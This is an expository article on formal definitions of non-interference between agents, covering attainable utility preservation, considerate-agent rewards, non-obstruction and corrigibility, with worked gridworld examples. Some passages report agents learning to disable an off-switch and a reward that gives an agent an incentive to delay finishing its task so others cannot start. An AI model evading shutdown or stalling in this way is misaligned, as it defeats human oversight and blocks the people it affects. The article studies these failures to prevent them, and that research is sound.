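# Defining Non-Interference Between Agents as Preserving Their Options or Attainable Utility

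## What a definition of non-interference has to specify

Non-interference between agents means that the behaviour of one agent (the acting agent) leaves another (the affected agent) able to do what it could otherwise have done. The agents may be people, robots or software. Since about 2020, AI safety researchers have proposed several formal definitions of non-interference. Most compare how much the affected agent can still achieve with how much it could have achieved if the acting agent had behaved in some harmless way instead. The definitions differ in what counts as achievement, how capable the affected agent is assumed to be and, above all, which harmless behaviour is used for the comparison.

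An agent can take away another agent's options without attacking it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world with a factory, a single key that opens it, and two agents that arrive one after the other, each to make a box. When the first agent learned only from its own reward, it made its box and left with the key, so the second agent could make nothing. The first agent had never met the second, and putting the key back would have taken little effort. A rule against damaging or deceiving others does not cover this case, or the case of a robot that parks in the only doorway.

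### The terms of reinforcement learning

Most of the definitions use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where each agent stands, where the key lies and which doors open. An *action* is something an agent can do in one time step. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the agent's action or the probabilities with which it picks among several. A *reward* is the number an agent receives after a step, and a goal is usually written as a reward function, for instance 1 for a finished box and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor*, γ, usually lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

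A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts these together: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards (the expected return) that an agent collects by following that policy from a state s:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

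The optimal value function is the same sum under the best available policy. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls this optimal value *attainable utility*. A slightly wider definition is more useful where the agent may not plan perfectly. In this wider sense, attainable utility is the expected return an agent can get for a given goal from a given state, under a stated assumption about how it behaves. Once the key has left the factory world, the second agent's attainable utility for making a box is zero, whatever we assume about its behavior.

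An MDP has one decision-maker. A *stochastic game*, or Markov game, extends it to many agents, each with its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all their simultaneous actions. One agent's value therefore depends on everyone's policies, which makes interference possible. If all agents but one follow fixed policies, the game reduces to an MDP for the remaining agent, with the others as part of its environment. Much of the literature takes this shortcut. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the other agents fixed policies and let them act only after the acting agent has finished. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) puts a simulated human user, a simulated human bystander and an AI assistant in one world at the same time, but again only the assistant learns.

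### Four places to fill

The example of the key seems clear because every sensible way of measuring the second agent's loss gives the same result. Small changes to the example make the results differ, so a general definition has to specify in advance which measure to use.

The usual form comes from work on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings while it does its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a penalty for side effects into a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. They wrote one large family of such measures as a weighted sum of f(value at the baseline − value now), taken over many goals or many states to reach. The values they had in mind were the acting agent's own. Give them to the affected agent instead, and the same form becomes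 a template for interference:

interference = f(quantity under the baseline − quantity under actual behaviour)

A definition of non-interference requires four choices: the quantity, the baseline, the rule f, and a model of how the affected agent behaves. The first three are explicit. The model is implicit in the quantity, because what an agent could achieve depends on how it would act.

The quantity to preserve might be attainable utility for one goal or for a list of goals. It might also be the number of states the affected agent can reach, or its empowerment, which is the maximum information, in bits, that its actions can carry about its future states. These measures can easily give different results. Suppose the first agent takes the factory key but leaves behind the key to a shop that nobody could enter before. The second agent can enter as many buildings as before, so a count of buildings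 shows no loss, but its attainable utility for making a box is still zero. A list of goals, in turn, misses any loss that doesn't matter to a goal on the list.

If the second agent had no intention of visiting the factory that day, the missing key makes no difference under the policy it will really follow, even though it would lose everything under the best policy for making boxes. Assuming the best policy can also understate interference. A perfect planner that knows the whole world would find a key hidden behind a loose brick, so under a definition based on such a planner, hiding the key where no ordinary visitor would look counts as almost no interference.

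A baseline is the state, action or policy that counts as "no interference". In the key example, it could be the situation in which the first agent found the factory, the future in which the first agent never came, or the future in which it came, made its box and put the key back. The second agent has a key in all three. But if a thief was going to take the key anyway, the choice of baseline matters, because the second agent has lost something compared with the original situation but nothing compared with the future in which the first agent never came.

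Finally, the definition has to specify a function f that determines how much a difference d counts as interference. Krakovna and colleagues consider two forms. The truncated difference, f(d) = max(d, 0), counts losses and ignores gains; the absolute difference, f(d) = |d|, counts both. The truncated form seems the natural choice for another agent's abilities, since people rarely object to gaining them. Turner and colleagues had a reason to use the absolute form. They measured the acting agent's own attainable utility, which rises when the agent evades shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the evasion. This reason mostly disappears when the definition measures the human's abilities instead. An agent that evades shutdown takes away the human's ability to switch it off, and the truncated form counts that loss if some goal on the list depends on that ability.

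A definition also has to specify what to do with the number that f produces. Krakovna and colleagues multiply it by a constant and subtract the result from the acting agent's reward, so a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. Yang and colleagues take the plain difference and say that an assistant disempowers a bystander whenever the difference is above zero. This test gives a yes or no but doesn't specify how much loss is too much.

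### From an agent's own abilities to those of others

The idea began as a way to fix badly written goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its reward concerns only the box. Nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage, so they considered penalizing change in general. They also saw that an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state would resist all change, including change caused by other agents. And they noted that side effects are only a proxy for negative externalities, or harms to others, which are what people care about, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

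For some years the proposals nonetheless measured the acting agent's own abilities. Krakovna and colleagues penalised actions that made other states harder for the agent to reach. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation penalised changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) then proposed a reward for preserving the ability to perform future tasks. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner described his results in this area as being about how an agent's pursuit of one goal affects its ability to pursue others.

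Measuring what the robot can still do is an odd way to detect damage to other people. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, told Turner that when a robot breaks someone's vase, the problem is that the owner no longer has a vase, and the robot's own lost ability to use it hardly matters. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities instead of the human's. Designers know which actions a robot has, whereas a human's are hard to measure, and he did not know how to deal with the problems this raises. His partial defence was that if the human can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then the robot's abilities limit how much the human can lose. This works only as far as the robot's abilities track the human's, and Turner conceded that they may not. A robot might get through more coffee per minute than its owner,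 for example. The limit gives no protection in the factory, where the first agent has the key and can still make as many boxes as it likes.

The 2020 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* listed settings with several agents as an open question, because existing work had studied how a single agent's actions affect its environment. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later added other agents' expected returns to the acting agent's reward, and Yang and colleagues measured the empowerment of a bystander the assistant does not serve.

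### Harm, help and non-interference

Avoiding harm is a different requirement, although its formal definitions look similar. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Their measure is her utility under a default action minus the utility she received, or zero if that difference is negative. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add an explicit test of causation, so that an event does harm when it causes utility to fall below a default level. They accept that people will disagree about this level, and they interpret a dispute over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life as a dispute about the default.

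Both accounts use welfare as the template's quantity. Welfare is what a person gets, while attainable utility and options concern what she could get. Taking the key on a day when nobody wants to use the factory interferes with others but may harm no one. Loud music outside the factory may make the workers miserable without removing any of their options. Attainable utility does equal expected welfare in one case, when the list of goals contains only the affected agent's true goal and the model of its behaviour matches what it will really do.

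An example of harm from Richens and colleagues also bears on interference, because it shows that it matters whether one truncates before or after averaging. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest; another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so if one averages over patients before truncating, neither does any harm. If one truncates for each patient before averaging, the second treatment harms one patient in ten, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. The same choice arises for an agent that loses the workshop key half the time and has a spare cut the other half, which may not count as interference under a definition that averages first.

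Unlike non-interference, cooperation requires active help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried reward functions of both kinds. One rewards the acting agent according to V(s′), the return that others can expect from the state s′ it leaves behind, so the agent gains by improving their position. With a modest weight on this term, the first agent in the factory world returned the key. With a large weight, it hauled extra materials to the factory for its successor, which reduced its own reward so much that the average reward of the two agents fell. Another reward function uses min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by raising others' expected return above its starting value. This term equals V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0), a constant minus the truncated loss, which is the template with the starting state as its baseline.

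Whether withholding help counts as interference depends on the baseline. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined, the bystander starts in a corner with a box blocking the way out, and the assistant, which can move any box, learns to leave it there. The bystander loses nothing compared with having an assistant that does nothing, since that assistant would also leave the box there. Yang and colleagues instead use an assistant that acts at random as the baseline, which presumably moves the box now and then. By their measure the bystander has lost empowerment, which they describe as disempowerment by omission.

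### A hub with five rooms

The definitions are easiest to compare on a case small enough to work through by hand. The affected agent stands in a hub with doors to five rooms. Rooms 1 to 4 are open and room 5 is locked. At each step the affected agent can try to enter any room or stay where it is. Trying a locked door leaves it in the hub, and entering a room ends its task, so it can enter at most one. It has one possible goal for each room, with a reward of 1 for entering that room and 0 otherwise. The state records where the affected agent is, which doors are locked, and how many steps remain in any freeze.

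The acting agent chooses once, before the affected agent moves, among four actions:

- do nothing;
- lock room 1 for good;
- lock room 1 for good and open room 5;
- freeze the affected agent for three steps.

As in the key example, locking room 1 puts one goal out of the bystander's reach and leaves the others unaffected. Opening room 5 at the same time keeps the number of open rooms the same but changes which ones are open, so the result depends on whether a definition counts rooms or tracks each goal separately. The freeze comes from Yang and colleagues, whose most capable assistant could hold the bystander still for three time steps. Freezing the bystander closes no doors, and how much it loses depends on the discount factor and on whether anything else in the hub changes while it cannot move.

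## Preserving other agents' attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has most of what a measure of interference needs. For each goal in a list, it compares what an agent can achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing. But Turner and colleagues wanted to stop an agent with a badly written reward from doing permanent damage before its designers could correct it, and their penalty measures only changes in the acting agent's own ability to achieve those goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later used other agents' values instead of the acting agent's own.

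### The AUP penalty term by term

AUP works with Q-values. For a given reward function, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each one. The agent must also have an action ∅ that does nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is then

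Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each term measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue one auxiliary goal, whether up or down. The penalty uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which means it compares each action with doing nothing (∅) in the same state and at that step only, so an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this kind of method, describes the same sum as a distance between two vectors, found by adding up the gaps between the Q-values after the action and the Q-values after doing nothing.

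The size of this sum depends on the units of reward. An agent's best policy for a goal is the same whether success pays 1 or 100, but with 100 the Q-values and the penalty are a hundred times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing (or, as an alternative, by the penalty of some mild action):

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

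R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here R is the reward for the agent's task and λ is a weight, which they loosely interpret as the designer's belief about how badly R might be wrong. One of their results is that, in most of their test worlds, the agent never reaches the goal if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal in these worlds gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so its Q-values for those goals all fall to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

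Dividing by the sum corrects only for a scale that all the auxiliary goals share. If one goal's rewards are a hundred times larger than the others', that goal still dominates both sums. This does little harm when one designer writes the whole list, but it becomes a problem when the goals belong to different people.

The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble the task. Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, used thirty such reward functions by default, and found that five were enough in their small grid worlds. They take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated, since an action such as wedging a crate into a corner makes many goals harder at once. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, with a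 single auxiliary reward function and an average in place of the scaled sum. Depending on the task, the penalty removed between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the side effects, measured as disturbance to green cell patterns that did not count toward the agent's reward. On three of the four tasks, the agent also earned about as much reward as the same learning algorithm without the penalty, or more. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note that they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent.

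### Absolute change or loss only

Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP that penalizes only decreases in the Q-values. It did as well as the full version in four of their five grid worlds and failed in the fifth, Correction, where an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. They used the absolute difference in the full version to discourage this kind of shutdown evasion.

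With a simpler version of AUP that looks only one step ahead, the agent still disabled the switch, even though this version uses absolute differences. This happened because Q(s, ∅) assumes the agent follows the best policy from the next step on, and for most auxiliary goals that policy is to disable the switch then. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives a return of 250, and waiting one step first gives 249, so the penalty is only 1. The version that passed simulates several further steps of doing nothing after each action, so it compares an agent that is still running with one that has shut down.

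A measure of another agent's losses would have the same weakness if it used optimal values. If the affected agent could still avert a loss by acting perfectly at the next step, the measure would show almost no interference, even if a real person would never react in time.

According to *Low impact agency*, AUP's penalty has the added benefit of discouraging an agent from amassing power or improving itself, since both would raise its Q-values. Penalizing gains in someone else's abilities in the same way is undesirable, because it would penalize an agent for unlocking a door for a stranger.

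### When one agent's abilities stand in for another's

AUP does protect people to some extent. In another of the grid worlds, a human paces back and forth across the agent's route and disappears if the agent bumps into them. An ordinary learning agent walks into the human, while the AUP agent avoids the collision. The penalty doesn't refer to what the human wants. It most likely works because the human's position is part of the state, so once the human is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes them, and its Q-values for the random goals change.

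So AUP protects the human in the same way it would protect a vase, by penalizing changes in the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. If the agent locks the human in a cupboard and keeps the key, it can still let the human out whenever an auxiliary goal requires it. Its Q-values therefore hardly change, even though the human can now do almost nothing.

The hub with five rooms gives a numerical example of the same gap. Suppose the acting agent could enter the rooms too, and its auxiliary goals are the affected agent's five goals. If it locks room 1 and nobody can open the door again, it loses one of the four goals it could have achieved, and the scaled penalty is 1/4. If it keeps a key that the affected agent doesn't have, the penalty is close to 0, but the affected agent loses just as much. AUP can also penalize an agent heavily when nobody else has lost anything, as when a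 robot drains its own battery and can no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals.

An agent's own abilities are therefore a good proxy for another agent's only when the two have similar bodies, access and needs, which is a strong assumption for a household robot and its owner.

### Three rewards built from other agents' values

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues remove this assumption by using the other agents' value functions directly. The acting agent goes first, on its own. When it reaches a terminal state, which ends its task, the others act according to fixed policies. The acting agent may be unsure who they are or what they want, so it has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The functions might belong to different agents, or they might represent different goals that one agent could have. Until the end of its task the acting agent receives α₁ times its ordinary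 reward. On reaching a terminal state s′ it also receives

γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F summarizes how well off the others are in s′. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. With α₂ = 0 the others count for nothing, and a negative α₂ would train an agent to obstruct them. There are three definitions of F:

- expected return: Σ P(V) · V(s′);
- worst case: the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with a positive probability;
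- losses only: Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state.

The expected-return and worst-case versions also reward the acting agent for helping. The losses-only version doesn't reward help beyond the initial level, so it is the closest of the three to a definition of non-interference.

In the hub, the acting agent assigns each of the five goals a probability of 1/5. The affected agent gets a utility of 1 if the room it wants is open and 0 if it is locked. Four rooms are open at the start, so its average attainable utility is 4/5 = 0.8. After the acting agent locks room 1, the average is 3/5 = 0.6. The table also includes the action that locks room 1 and opens room 5. The table's last column applies AUP's scaled penalty to the affected agent's values, so higher numbers are worse.

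| Action | Expected return | Worst case | Losses only | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lock room 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Lock room 1, open room 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Under expected return, exchanging room 1 for room 5 counts as harmless, because the gain for someone who wants room 5 cancels the loss for someone who wants room 1. Under the losses-only version, the exchange scores the same as locking room 1. The AUP penalty is twice as large as for locking room 1, because the newly opened door counts as a second change. Penalizing the exchange more because it also opens a door is hard to defend as a measure of interference, which is a good reason to count only losses when the abilities belong to another agent.

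The worst case is 0 in every row, because each row leaves at least one room locked. Since room 5 is locked from the start, an acting agent with this reward could also lock the other four rooms without losing any reward. Looking only at the worst case protects against rare disasters, but it doesn't protect anyone else once one goal is already unattainable.

Under the losses-only version, the best policy might still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out in a 2021 preprint of the same work. The minimum applies to each value function separately, so a gain for one agent cannot cancel a loss for another, but gains and losses for the same goal can cancel. For example, an agent that breaks the nearest hammer, adding three steps to its successor's task, can make up for this by leaving the key three steps closer.

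They illustrate the three versions with a doll that six agents want to play with, one after another. Each agent enters and leaves by its own door and loses 1 reward for every step. The acting agent plays first and then decides where to leave the doll. Under the expected-return version, it puts the doll as close as possible to the majority. Under the worst-case version, it minimizes the distance to the agent furthest away. When only losses count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move that helps the majority would hurt agent 6, and the help would not count. An agent that considers only its own future abilities leaves the doll at its own door, and one with no extra reward takes the doll with it when it leaves.

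### The kitchen experiments

A simulated kitchen gives the clearest comparison between considering another agent's abilities and considering one's own. The acting agent prepares some food, then another agent cooks, with a penalty of 1 for every step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the acting agent with three different rewards. The first was for its own task only. The second added to this the return it could expect if it had to do the next agent's task itself, while the third instead added the next agent's own expected return. The second reward follows *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, where the agent might have to carry out further tasks in the world it leaves behind, but omits that method's baseline.

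The results are step differences, the number of extra steps an agent needed compared with doing its task from the initial state without considering anyone else. Each cell below gives the acting agent's difference first and the next agent's second, and ∞ means the next agent could not finish.

| Scenario | Own task only | Own future abilities | Next agent's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, ∞ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
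| Peanut | 0, ∞ | 1, ∞ | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the acting agent takes its ingredients from the fridge, and everything left inside spoils unless the agent uses a step to close the door. The two agents have the same abilities, so the reward is the same whichever agent's abilities it uses.

In Peanut, preparing the food contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for most cooks, but the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. An acting agent that imagines itself as the next cook cleans for only one step, so the next agent cannot cook at all. The considerate agent takes two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next agent can cook without any extra steps.

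Salt has a milder version of the same problem. The acting agent is tall, so if it assumes it will be the one coming back, it may return the salt to the top shelf, where the shorter agent needs an extra step to reach it. In Cookies, the next agent needs a hot oven, and both kinds of forward-looking agent switch it on early, which saves the next agent two steps. They help rather than just avoid interfering because they use expected return without a baseline.

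The four scenarios were designed to bring out these differences, and the acting agent knew the next agent's value function for certain. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a 2021 workshop version, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues add that all the worlds are deterministic and that they ran each experiment ten times. The results show that an agent with the correct values behaves correctly where relying on its own abilities would lead it to act wrongly, but they don't show that a robot could obtain those values. AUP was not tested in the kitchen, though it should fail in Peanut for the same reason, since its penalty accounts only for the agent's own allergies.

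### Raising the caring coefficient

In the factory world, a modest weight on the successor made the acting agent return the key, and a large one made it haul extra materials. In the workshop version, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues retrained the agent for each value of the weight, α₂, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. In the preprint's version of the task, the agent loses 12 for leaving extra wood, on top of the usual 1 per step. This is more than the successor gains, so the average reward of the two agents falls at large weights.

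One number therefore controls both whether the agent refrains from taking the key and how far it goes to help. A designer who raises it to be sure the agent won't take the key also makes the agent help more. The losses-only version separates the two effects, because the agent gains nothing by hauling wood once its successor is as well off as in the initial state.

A large weight on one agent can also make the acting agent interfere with another. In another experiment, three agents walk to the same exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. With no weight on agent 2, the acting agent takes the short path, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10 it gives up 50 to build a fence, which protects the garden from everyone and forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. The acting agent gave agent 3 the same weight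 as itself, but under these weights agent 3's extra steps counted for much less than the garden.

### Counting the skills others can still start

Another version of the reward requires less knowledge of other agents. It uses only the states in which they can start using their skills, rather than their value functions. These skills are *options* in the reinforcement learning sense: each consists of a set of states where an agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. At the end of its task, the acting agent receives α₂ times the probability that the next skill someone tries can start from the state the acting agent leaves behind. If all the skills are equally likely to be tried, this reward is proportional to the number that can start from that state. When the skills considered were all available at the beginning, the reward measures how many of them the agent has preserved.

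In the example, five other agents may want to use a locked mail room. The acting agent collects a package and then has to leave the key in one of three places. Only two of the five agents can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area, which is the furthest away. The acting agent leaves the key in Room 1 when α₂ = 1, in Room 2 when α₂ = 5, and in the Common Area when α₂ = 25.

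Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ as a budget for how much inconvenience the agent will accept. Each step subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and there is no discounting, so at a weight of 5, serving 80% of the agents instead of 40% is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 steps. Serving the remaining agent, E, is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 more step, which is too little to justify the longer walk, so E is locked out of the mail room. An average over agents allows this whenever serving the excluded agent would reduce the acting agent's reward enough.

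Counting skills also ignores how hard they are to use. A key at the far end of a long corridor counts the same as one by the door, as long as the other agent can start the skill of fetching it. Another variant weights each skill by its value in the final state, but then the acting agent needs the value functions after all.

### Where the values come from

None of the experiments deals with how an agent would learn what others value. The preprint suggests observing the environment over time, running simulations or crowdsourcing, and the workshop version warns that an agent with the wrong values might do more damage by trying to help. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had earlier tried to avoid this problem with an agent that estimates another agent's reward as the reward it would itself receive if the two swapped places. This method requires no knowledge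 of the other agent's reward function, but it assumes that both agents like and dislike at least some of the same things. In Peanut, an agent without an allergy would presumably still leave the kitchen contaminated, even if it imagined itself in the next cook's place.

Even correct values may not be comparable across agents. If one person's rewards run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, adding them gives the second person's losses a hundred times the weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that separate caring coefficients could put the agents on a common scale, but acknowledge that the right coefficients may be hard to know.

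### An incentive never to finish

Because the acting agent receives F only at the end of its task, it can avoid a bad value of F by never ending the task. Suppose it receives a reward of −1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. Continuing forever gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so whenever α₂ · F is below −100, the best policy is to keep going. This can happen even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If its successor needs 25 steps for its own task, V is −25 even when nothing has been left in its way, and a weight of 5 brings the term to −125. The other agents cannot start until the acting agent finishes, so a term meant to make it considerate leads it to block them all.

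Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the expected-return reward if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. The best policy then finishes with probability 1, because a policy that might continue forever has an expected return of minus infinity, and any policy that is certain to finish does better. All their experiments used a discount factor of 1, so the problem did not arise in them.

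As written, the losses-only reward does not solve the problem, because min(V(s′), V(s₀)) is still −25 for an agent that leaves everything as it found it. Subtracting V(s₀) from each term would help, because an agent that caused no loss would then receive 0 at the end and have no reason to delay the end. An agent that had caused a large loss would still have a reason to delay it.

### Acting at the same time

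In most shared places people don't wait for the robot to finish. An agent that carries a tool around all day and puts it back in the evening has interfered with everyone who needed it in the meantime, but a reward that looks only at the final state would find nothing wrong. The 2021 preprint includes an extension for this case, which the 2022 conference paper leaves out. At every step, the acting agent receives its own reward plus a weighted share of the reward that it believes the others are receiving:

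r = α₁ · r₁ + Σᵢ αᵢ · (expected reward of agent i at this step)

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried it in the factory world with two agents present at once and a single key. The second agent followed a fixed policy. It took the key if it was available, returned it after making its box, and otherwise waited at the place where the acting agent might leave it. The acting agent settled on one of three policies, depending on α₂:

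| α₂ | Behaviour of the acting agent | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's reward is enough to make returning it worthwhile. Waiting for the second agent lowers the acting agent's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if the acting agent puts more weight on the second agent's reward than on its own.

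This formula handles the borrowed tool, but it no longer measures attainable utility. It adds up the rewards the second agent receives under its fixed policy, and it has no baseline. On a day when the second agent did not want a box, the acting agent could take the key without a penalty. Assuming a fixed policy also hides a problem that arises when both agents try to be considerate. If each had a weight above 1 and followed the policy in the last row of the table, each would wait for the other to take the key, and neither would make a box.

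## Requiring that no goal becomes harder to reach: non-obstruction

Turner's 2020 definition of *non-obstruction* covers a set of goals that the affected agent might have, including goals it doesn't have today. It requires that none of them becomes harder to achieve, even if others become easier. Losing the factory key therefore counts as obstruction even on a day when nobody wants a box.

Turner calls an AI *corrigible* if people can correct it and it doesn't manipulate them. He argued that people would want such an AI largely because they don't know exactly what their own goals are. If an AI obstructs none of the goals they might turn out to have, a mistake in its design does limited damage.

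### The definition and a small game

Turner models a human and an AI as players in a game that branches like a tree. The human begins by deciding whether to switch the AI on. A goal P is a payoff function, which gives a number to each possible ending. The function pol takes a goal and returns the plan the human would really follow to pursue it. An AI with policy π is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

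for every P in S: V_P(on | pol(P), π) ≥ V_P(off | pol(P), π)

Here V_P is the human's attainable utility for P, the expected payoff when the human follows pol(P) and the AI follows π. The AI obstructs the human if turning it on lowers V_P for any goal P in S, compared with leaving it off. The inequality compares what would happen in the two cases, so an AI that causes a disaster by accident obstructs people just as much as one that planned it. The AI doesn't need to have a goal, and Turner would apply the same test to a simple tool or to hiring an employee.

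His example is a game with three endings. If the AI stays off, the human chooses between donuts and dogs. If the human switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the human has no further move. Take three goals, each of which pays 1 for one ending and 0 for the others:

| Goal | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
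| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An AI that picks pancakes obstructs people who want donuts or dogs. One that picks donuts obstructs people who want dogs, and one that picks dogs obstructs people who want donuts. Pancakes were out of reach before, but making them available doesn't compensate people who wanted something else.

The AI follows the same policy whatever the human wants. If this policy leads to a single ending, the ending no longer depends on P. With the AI off, the human's plan depends on P, so people with different goals end up in different places. An AI can preserve this dependence by responding to what the human does. If it took an order and then served it, all three goals would be worth 1, even though the AI would still have only one policy and no advance knowledge of P. Turner sketches a general version where the human announces a goal at each turn and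 the AI takes the best action for it.

An AI that always serves pancakes is also non-obstructive if every goal in S ranks pancakes first. It can obstruct some goals when S contains goals that favor different outcomes.

### Why an average can miss the loss

In the hub with five rooms, locking room 1 and opening room 5 leaves average attainable utility at 0.8. But attainable utility for entering room 1 falls from 1 to 0, so the acting agent has obstructed that goal. Under non-obstruction, this counts the same as locking room 1 without opening room 5.

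The average hides the loss because it weights every room equally. If the affected agent wants room 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the same exchange lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.4. Turner points out that a non-obstructive agent can't lower the average under any weighting of the goals in S, because none of the terms falls. Conversely, if an agent obstructs some goal, the average falls under a weighting that puts all the weight on that goal. Non-obstruction is therefore a natural requirement when nobody knows how likely each goal is.

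The losses-only reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues is less strict than non-obstruction, because it multiplies each loss by the probability of the goal and weighs the total against the acting agent's own reward. A goal with a probability of 1% therefore gets very little protection. Non-obstruction rules out any action that causes a loss on that goal, even though the goal is unlikely.

### Which goals, how much loss and over what period

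How strict non-obstruction is depends mostly on S. If S contains only the affected agent's true goal, the acting agent only has to avoid making that goal harder to reach. If S contains every conceivable payoff function, hardly any action is acceptable, since every irreversible action makes some goal unachievable. For example, breaking an egg obstructs the goal of keeping that egg whole. Turner sets aside silly goals, such as nobody ever activating an AI, and a designer might also leave out harmful ones, such as torture.

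The level of detail in S also matters. Suppose S for the hub contains only the goal of getting into any one of the rooms. The acting agent could then lock three of the four open rooms without obstructing that goal. If S instead contains a separate goal for each room, locking any of the four is an obstruction. If S also contains the goal of keeping room 5 shut, the acting agent can't change any door without obstructing a goal. The definition gives no reason to prefer one of these lists, so the choice has to be based on something else, such as knowledge of what people in the hub usually want.

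Read literally, the inequality fails if the AI uses a little electricity that the human had a use for. Turner therefore allows a small decrease, and in a later exchange he and a critic agreed on a margin, for instance that the human should keep at least 98% of the attainable utility for each goal. With a percentage, the result depends on how the payoffs are written. Adding 100 to every payoff of a goal changes neither the best plan nor whether the exact inequality holds, but losing room 1 then lowers attainable utility from 101 to 100, which is less than 1% and passes the test. A margin needs payoffs on a common scale, perhaps with 0 for the worst ending and 1 for the best. Permitted losses can also accumulate. If 35 systems arrive in turn and each leaves people with 98% of what they had before, about half remains.

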